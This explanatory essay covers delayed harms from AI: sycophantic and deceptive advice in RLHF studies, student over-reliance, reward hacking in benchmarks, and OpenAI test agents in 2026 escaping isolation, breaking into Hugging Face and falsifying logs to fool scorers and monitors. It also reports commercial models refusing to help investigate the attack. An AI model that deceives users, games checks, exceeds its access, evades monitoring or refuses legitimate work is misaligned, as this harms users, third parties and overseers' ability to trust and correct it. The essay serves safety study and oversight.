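A developer can test a trading program on a simulated market crash because the program makes the trades itself, but when a chatbot gives advice, the user decides whether to act on it. Someone might ask it whether to leave a job, find the answer helpful, rate the conversation highly and resign a week later. If resigning was a mistake, they may not find out for a year, and the high rating will stay on record.

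### A rating made before the outcome

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgments, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. People usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends. If its value depends on what they do next, they have to guess the outcome, and the chatbot's own words may be their main evidence.

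Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the guess from the result. Both of their quantities are averages of the user's utility, which is how well things turn out by the user's own preferences:

- The foresight value is the utility to expect if the world is as the user believes it to be after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the utility to expect on an estimate of the world that does not depend on what the chatbot wrote.

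Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the available sets has it. A purchase that meets the need scores 1, a purchase that doesn't scores −1, and no purchase scores 0.

| Chatbot's answer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the sets has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One of the sets has 8K (false) | Buys that set | 1 | −1 |

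Training that rewards the foresight value favours the false answer. The customer who buys the set is sincerely satisfied, so a more careful questionnaire at that moment would not help. The false answer is an exploit by the earlier test for telling exploits from side effects, because an honest chatbot would score 0 instead of 1.

Liang and colleagues distinguish this problem from one that other researchers had already studied, in which raters cannot see everything an AI system did. Here the rater can read the whole conversation and still misjudge it by wrongly predicting its consequences.

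### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on advice about online shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the list of features, which the customer can learn only by asking. Some entries are blank, so the honest answer is sometimes "I don't know".

The customer has one absolute requirement, and may also want the lowest price. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if the customer requires 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

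The chatbots were small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's freely available models from 2023 and 2024. A larger Llama model played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop whose service it preferred. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

In one version, the simulated customer picked a shop straight after the conversations, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight simulation, the larger model first predicted what the customer would discover after the purchase, such as that the television lacked 8K, and then picked a shop. The table gives results for the Llama 2 chatbot in the online shop, with ratings converted to a five-point scale.

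| When the customer judged | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 4.0 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, and they gave almost perfect ratings. Ratings rose during training while utility fell, and the same happened with restaurants and courses. A training method that learned from a fixed set of comparisons, instead of generating and scoring new answers as it went, did less damage, with a utility of −0.51.

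The damage also spread beyond shopping. The researchers trained a Llama 3 chatbot only on shop conversations and used a standard test to measure how well it recognised invented answers to questions. Its accuracy was 57 percent before training, 50 percent after training on immediate judgments, and 58 percent after hindsight training.

The last row of the table matters because the chatbot's own model is less knowledgeable than the large one. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is acceptable as long as it never sees the conversation, since the chatbot then cannot use the conversation to make its forecast more favourable. This does prevent that kind of influence, but training could still favour advice whose results the simulator overestimates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a useless supplement cures headaches, a chatbot can score well by recommending it, without persuading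 anyone.

Ratings given in hindsight also reflect only what the customer would find out. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes described only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. It met the requirement, so the customer had no complaint and would never learn of the $180 overpayment. The researchers attribute this failure to what they call partial hindsight, in which the customer learns about the purchase but not about the alternatives. They also tested a version that revealed everything, which aligned ratings and utility more closely, but few real shoppers get that much information.

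### Two hundred human shoppers

To check the results with people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and had each shop with a Llama 3 chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. They then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

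| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared them this way might have released the worse one. Participants' immediate ratings of the worse chatbot were not significantly correlated with how well their purchases turned out.

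The shoppers did not pay for anything or take anything home, and they learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes. The experiment therefore shows that people change their ratings when they get more information, but not how they would rate advice after living with a bad choice for a year. Outcomes in the shop were also easy to simulate, because a list of features determined whether a purchase was good. Someone deciding whether to resign has no such list, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need a more elaborate simulation.

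They offer a mathematical argument that longer hindsight helps. Suppose a person's wellbeing each month lies between 0 and 1, and each later month counts for 1 percent less than the one before. All future months together are then worth at most 100. If a rater compares two pieces of advice after seeing *N* months of results, the comparison can be wrong by at most:

0.99^(*N*+1) ÷ (1 − 0.99)

After one year this limit is 88, so it guarantees very little. It takes about 38 years to fall to 1. This is a worst case, and for a customer with the wrong television a day is enough. But it shows that hindsight removes the problem only when the simulated future is long enough to include the harm.

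The simulated customer deserves some caution too. The researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. A simulator that agreed with people only three times in four would still pass a test of ten scenarios about 6 percent of the time (0.75^10). The chatbots were also small by the standards of 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. The incentive does not depend on the size of the model, though, because it comes from the moment at which somebody gives the rating. (Asking for approval before an outcome is known can also be a deliberate safeguard.)

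### Students who lose the chatbot

A buyer can easily recognise bad advice about a television afterwards. The harm is harder to notice when a chatbot does a student's exercises, because the student gets correct answers and good marks but never develops the skill.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. They assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took a closed-book exam on similar problems. During practice, one group had only books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which had correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and instructions to give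 hints but withhold the answer.

| Average grade (0 to 1) | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Exam without AI | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

With GPT Base, practice grades were 48 percent higher and exam grades 17 percent lower than with books and notes. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work.

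Bastani and colleagues think the pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. Another possible explanation is that it taught them mistakes, since it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it the pupils' most common question, "What is the answer?" But pupils did not do clearly worse on exam questions whose practice versions GPT Base had most often solved with faulty reasoning.

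A later set of experiments supports them, because its chatbot had the correct solutions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. About half, chosen at random, could consult OpenAI's GPT-5 while they worked on the first problems. The researchers then took it away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

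| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the chatbot could pass that check without knowing any arithmetic. The second experiment tested people before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was too small to distinguish from chance.

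In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with access said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the last problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints and 89 percent for those who had not used it. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference, although the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

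Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day, because the researchers tested people immediately. Some of the skipping may have come from annoyance at losing a useful tool halfway through a poorly paid task. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the effects build up or fade with daily use. They worry that if the effects build up, people will notice them only when they are hard to reverse.

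In both studies, the harm was detectable within the hour, as soon as participants took a test without the chatbot. Outside an experiment, a pupil might not take such a test until the end of the year. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought GPT Base was a success.

However, those practice grades would not necessarily push a developer towards the harmful design. Pupils using GPT Tutor got much higher practice grades than those using GPT Base, with no measurable harm to their exam grades. GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions to work from, so the trial cannot show whether hints alone would have done as well. If they would, a developer could avoid the learning loss without sacrificing practice grades. Ratings might still favour the harmful design if pupils prefer a chatbot that just gives the answer, but the trial did not test this by training a chatbot on pupils' ratings.

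### Flattery and quarrels

Flattery is a clearer case of an exploit because people give it better ratings. AI researchers call it sycophancy, a term that also covers excessive agreement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, put questions about personal problems to 11 leading models. On 2,000 online forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other members decided they had, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

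The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their conduct or to disapprove of it. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

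In messages to the other person in a dispute, 75 percent of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. Warnings may not help much, since in another of the experiments people trusted the same advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Because the researchers compared flattery only with disapproval, they could not tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. They had tried neutral answers, but participants often took them as approval. They also measured people's intentions and messages, not what they did later, and did not follow anyone for weeks to see whether friendships suffered. The "dependence" in the paper's title also refers to a stated intention, as participants said after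 one session that they wanted to return.

Flattered users are unlikely to report the problem. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". If the advice leads a user not to apologize to a friend, the friend has the best evidence that something went wrong, but nobody asks the friend to rate the advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a real case of flattery that was soon discovered. It followed an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT at the time.

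| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The detection lag was three days from release. The update had several parts, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each part had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattery, OpenAI listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the updated model's faults.

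Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests went well, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. But OpenAI had no test for flattery and chose to trust the users' quick ratings, a decision it later called wrong.

Users also noticed the problem after the release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of a chatbot that praised almost any idea and supported outright delusions. Users could see the fault in the text, just as the fires and collisions were visible on screen in the boat race. They could also compare the answers with those they had received a week earlier. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering every month for two years, users would probably have been much less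 alarmed by the same result.

Three days was still long enough to expose many people, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Withdrawing the model stopped further flattery but did not help users who had already acted on it. Nobody could have learned in three days how many users broke off a friendship or quit a job because of the update, and OpenAI did not report any such figure.

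Even the measurable effects took longer to establish. The first version of Cheng and colleagues' study appeared in October 2025, more than five months after OpenAI withdrew the update. The harm could be measured in a single session per participant, but as far as Cheng and colleagues knew, no one had run such an experiment sooner. Their test of the forum posts also suggests that ordinary models flatter people a good deal without prompting the complaints that the GPT-4o update did.

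OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that advice was bad, as the shoppers did when they learned about their televisions. It may not help with flattery, because the participants who had talked to the flattering chatbot were more inclined to come back. A company that measured long-term satisfaction by whether people return could end up rewarding flattery over a longer period.

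## Long tasks, and harm that lands outside the test

AI agents (here, language models that can run programs and use other computers) can do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was not running the test, but the agents attacked it because they were trying to pass.

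### One verdict on thousands of actions

An agent that works for hours might take 5,000 actions before anyone judges the result. Suppose each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of being an improper shortcut, such as opening a file that contains the answers. The chance of at least one shortcut is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or 39 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for a task of 50 actions. The real difference may be larger, because an agent that has run out of legitimate approaches has more reason to cheat than one that has just started.

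Longer tasks are also harder to check. People could catch the circling boat because a whole race lasted minutes. Spending ten seconds on each of the 5,000 actions would take about 14 hours, so most reviewers will look only at the finished product.

Training has a similar weakness. If an agent gets a single reward at the end, simple reinforcement learning methods make every action in a successful run more likely, including any that caused damage. In one example from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an agent in training had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time there. It received a reward because the post was exactly what the task had asked for.

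### How long the tasks have become

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model runs for two hours. The model might need ten minutes or a whole day.

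For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could not settle on an estimate, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

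| How METR treats attempts that involve cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the four attempts are left out. Depending on how cheating is treated, its time horizon could therefore be below, well above or exactly 20 hours.

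METR considers none of its three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take people about a day, so a figure of 270 hours is far outside its range. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit for the middle figure is more than five years of full-time work. METR thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, judging by the model's other benchmark scores and the general trend.

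The lowest figure is the best guide to how much honest work a customer would get. It may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. It may also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as honest success in all three figures.

### An experiment with chains of steps

METR's test was not designed to show whether longer tasks cause more cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) looked at this more directly by linking short tasks into chains. Its four kinds of work are processing data, investigating computer logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding datasets from scattered files. Each has six steps, which agents attempt either separately or in chains of two to seven tasks, where later steps need the output of earlier ones. The agents had 15 minutes per task and no internet access.

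The benchmark scores each run twice. A program outside the agent's reach recalculates the results to check whether they are right. A set of rules then decides whether the agent cheated, based on a log of its commands and the files it opened or changed. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had flagged and disagreed with three of the flags. He found no cheating in 50 runs that the rules had not flagged. The rules can still miss tricks that nobody has thought of, so the cheating rates are lower bounds.

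In one case, an agent had to prepare data, train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission and found that it looked only for a model file and three accuracy figures. The agent submitted an empty file with plausible, made-up figures. The submission passed the automatic check, and only recalculating the accuracy on hidden data exposed it.

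Thaman tested 13 models on standard tasks and on harder versions, which had more data, stricter limits and more hidden checks but the same opportunities to cheat. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Runs with cheating, standard tasks | Runs with cheating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
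| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

On the standard tasks, Opus 4.5 got 88.5 percent of the results right and o3 got 87.9 percent. The two models would look equally good to someone who compared only the finished work, but o3 cheated in about one run in eight and Opus 4.5 in none.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model, V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated far more often. This supports the idea that training on rewards encourages cheating, although the models' later training also differed in other ways.

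Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. Thaman thinks the jump comes from how the tasks are designed. In the first four steps, an agent can check its own work, for example by counting records. The fifth step is the first scored on criteria the agent cannot see, such as accuracy on hidden data, so the agent has more reason to fake an answer because it cannot tell whether an honest one will pass.

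If so, the results are not evidence that length alone causes cheating, because every chain of five also includes a hidden check. Longer real tasks probably contain more steps that an agent cannot verify, which would have the same effect. The harder versions gave similar results. Their median honest solution took 23 actions, compared with 12 for the standard versions, and none of the 13 models cheated less on them.

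The jump is based on a small number of chains. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, or 65 per length in all, so the average rate of 8.1 percent at length five corresponds to about five chains with cheating. The lowest rates are also hard to explain. The paper reports 0.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3 on data processing, but ten sets of six steps make only 60 results, so a single case of cheating would be 1.7 percent. The large gaps between models are more trustworthy than the small ones.

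When Thaman took the simple precautions of hiding unnecessary files, protecting the scoring program and verifying each step, the share of runs with cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before. He expects these precautions to become less effective as models learn subtler tricks. The agents had no internet access, so the benchmark could not show what they would do to anyone outside it.

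### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can break into software. In each, the agent must use a specified weakness to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test in July with its usual safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. The agents worked in isolated environments and were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. Most of the activity that followed came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

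The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for other ways to pass, and on 8 July one of them found a way to leave messages that others could read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. Agents that OpenAI allowed more reasoning were more likely to join in.

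Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. On 11 July, some of them began breaking into Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part.

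Over three days, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. A few agents refused to take part, but METR found that, of 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent joined the attack.

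### Who noticed, and when

The incident had a long history inside OpenAI, and the agents also reached other organisations. The table shows the dates of the main events and of an earlier incident involving Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for older people.

| What happened (2026) | Date of action | Date noticed | Who noticed | Date made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
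| Agents in training leave each other notes on an internal OpenAI server | From 12 May | Late May | An OpenAI team | August |
| Incident involving a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI | Reported to the government on 10 September |
| Agents take administrator control of the internal server | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | August |
| Agents use another company's customer account to store data | 9–13 July | By 20 July | OpenAI | 28 July |
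| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| OpenAI's agents turn out to be responsible | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | 21 July |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days and cut off access. It had a security team and an automated system that looked for unusual activity, and the harm was happening on its own servers. The attack took place mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. This suggests it could have responded sooner.

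Finding the cause took another week because each company had only part of the evidence. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but had not connected them with the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack because the agents moved on to its research systems. An alert about that activity on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day OpenAI found Hugging Face users' credentials among the agents' stored files. By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of its responsibility.

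OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. A team saw an agent using the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were sending messages through the internal server, but the staff on duty advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. The people responsible for security incidents did not understand the message board's importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

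The agents' activity then crashed the server on 4 July, and OpenAI closed the route they had used to take control of it. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the following evening. The repair had removed one way of cheating without making the agents any less inclined to look for others.

The Medicare incident took much longer to come to light. OpenAI learned of it at least six weeks after it happened and told the government twelve weeks after. Anthropic and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026.

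### Whether the attack was a reward exploit

The attack was clearly linked to scoring, but METR and OpenAI describe the link differently. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test. In its August summary, OpenAI still called cheating by looking up solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show this.

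METR's explanation is more convincing. Many of the agents already had a correct flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. Because METR looked mostly at activity between 7 and 13 July, its conclusion does not explain why agents had started cheating in training weeks earlier.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent could have submitted the flag on the first evening and passed. The attack did not improve any scores. Under the earlier test, a harmful act is an exploit rather than a side effect only if avoiding the harm would have lowered the reward, so this was a failed attempt at an exploit.

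Similar behaviour had succeeded in training. Besides the agent that changed the time on a post, OpenAI found one that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward. In a later review of one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour.

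The shortcuts did little visible damage in the training episodes where they earned rewards, but they probably made the model more likely to look for shortcuts later. The damage came in a later test, to Hugging Face, which had no part in the training. Neither the training reward nor the ExploitGym score included any effect on Hugging Face.

OpenAI cannot rerun that training without the shortcuts, so it can't be sure how much of the behaviour they caused. The test conditions also mattered. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they had the instructions and software that customers get in ChatGPT.

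The dates of the Medicare incident do not establish whether it was an exploit. Some incidents may be accidents. For example, if testers tell an agent to attack a practice system but leave a connection open by mistake, the agent might attack a real one. It would be doing the task as it understood it, and a better scoring rule would not have prevented the damage. If the agent gained nothing by attacking the real system, the damage would be a side effect.

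### How much the logs can show

Harm from agents may be among the easiest kinds to trace, because computers record what agents do. Hugging Face used AI systems to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, rather than the days it would normally have expected. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later, fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI identified its own role one day after the alert of 19 July.

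OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later tested its current monitors on the old records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI knew what to look for by then, so the monitors might do less well on unfamiliar behavior.

This is a good argument about the Hugging Face attack. The damage was immediate and visible in the records, so the lag came from people not looking or not acting on what they saw. OpenAI has since changed its rules. When a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. (A company can also require approval before each risky step.)

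METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and used about $400,000 worth of computing on about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the activity. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

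The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run a freely available model on its own computers instead.

Agents may also falsify the records. Those in the July test aimed to hide how they had obtained their flags, and some developed a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All were small trials, and the steps needed to set up the deception were still visible, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more elaborate cases.

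OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the records its scorers and monitors use. The two reports may cover different records, but OpenAI's claim is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and neither found much evidence of attempts to deceive human investigators.

Logs also record only what happens on the systems that keep them. During the attack, agents copied some private data to places on the internet that anyone could open. If a stranger downloaded the data and uses it next year, OpenAI's logs will not show that, and the victim may have no reason to connect it with an AI test.

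On 26 June, METR reported finding some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It argued that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably also detect more dangerous behaviour. That same day, agents took administrator control of OpenAI's internal server, and OpenAI's staff took nine days to recognise that this had happened. METR had credited OpenAI's monitoring of models in everyday internal use, which did not cover the ExploitGym tests.

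METR also warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models have learned to evade the monitors. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve tools. In Thaman's benchmark, models that showed their reasoning gave no explicit reason for 28 percent of their exploits, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would probably have missed them.

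## Predicting late outcomes from early signals

Logs can show what an AI agent did yesterday, but not what harm its actions will cause next year. People have to predict that harm from something they can measure now, which statisticians call a surrogate. For example, doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Lowering high blood pressure brings a patient no immediate benefit, as Ellenberg explained in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993), but trials have shown that it reduces that risk. The makers of a new drug for high blood pressure therefore only have to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

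### The surrogate index

One signal rarely captures everything that matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a single prediction of the late one:

1. Take past records that contain both the early outcomes and the late one, and learn which late outcome usually follows each combination of early outcomes.
2. Run a new experiment and measure only the early outcomes.
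3. Predict each participant's late outcome from the past relationship, then compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Write *S* for the early outcomes, *X* for what researchers knew about people beforehand and *Y* for the late outcome:

index(*s*, *x*) = average *Y* among past people with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*

Predicted effect = average index of the treated group − average index of the comparison group

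Suppose a school wants to know how a new tutoring program will affect an exam at the end of the year. After a month, it can count the exercises each pupil does per week and give everyone a quiz without the program. In last year's records, one more exercise a week went with 0.5 more points on the exam among pupils with equal quiz scores. One more quiz point went with 0.4 more exam points among pupils who did equally many exercises. In the experiment, pupils with the program do 6 more exercises a week and score 10 points lower on the quiz, so the predicted effect on the exam is:

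0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1

If the school had counted only exercises, it would have reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose that last year each extra exercise went with one extra quiz point. Each exercise would then have appeared to be worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 exam points, and the school would have predicted an effect of +5.4.

The prediction is right only under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Apart from differences that researchers know about and adjust for, the two groups in the experiment differ only in the treatment. Random assignment takes care of this.
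- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same early outcomes, treated and untreated people do equally well in the end. This fails if the program bores some pupils so much that they stop studying in spring, because neither early signal measures boredom.
- **Comparability.** The same early outcomes lead to the same late outcome, on average, in the past records and in the experiment. This fails if last year's pupils did their exercises themselves and the new program practically does the exercises for them.

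*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses another threat, hidden causes. If some pupils get help from their parents, they may do better on both the quiz and the exam, and the records will make a better quiz score seem to improve exam results more than it does. Athey and colleagues prove that no test of the early data can show whether all the assumptions hold.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a program whose long-term effect was already known. In the 1980s, California ran GAIN, a program to help welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to GAIN and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over nine years, GAIN raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and predicted them from its early results, using the records of 13,725 people in three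 other counties to learn how early and later results were related.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index's prediction for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's benefit was large at first and then faded, so the average over six quarters was nearly double the true figure. The index came close to the true figure because it accounted for fading elsewhere.

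Nobody could have made this impressive prediction after six quarters, because people in the other counties had entered the program at about the same time and their nine-year records did not exist yet. A researcher working then would have needed an older program with similar participants, and would not have known whether to stop after three quarters or six. The comparability assumption also failed a direct test, though the discrepancy was only about one point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

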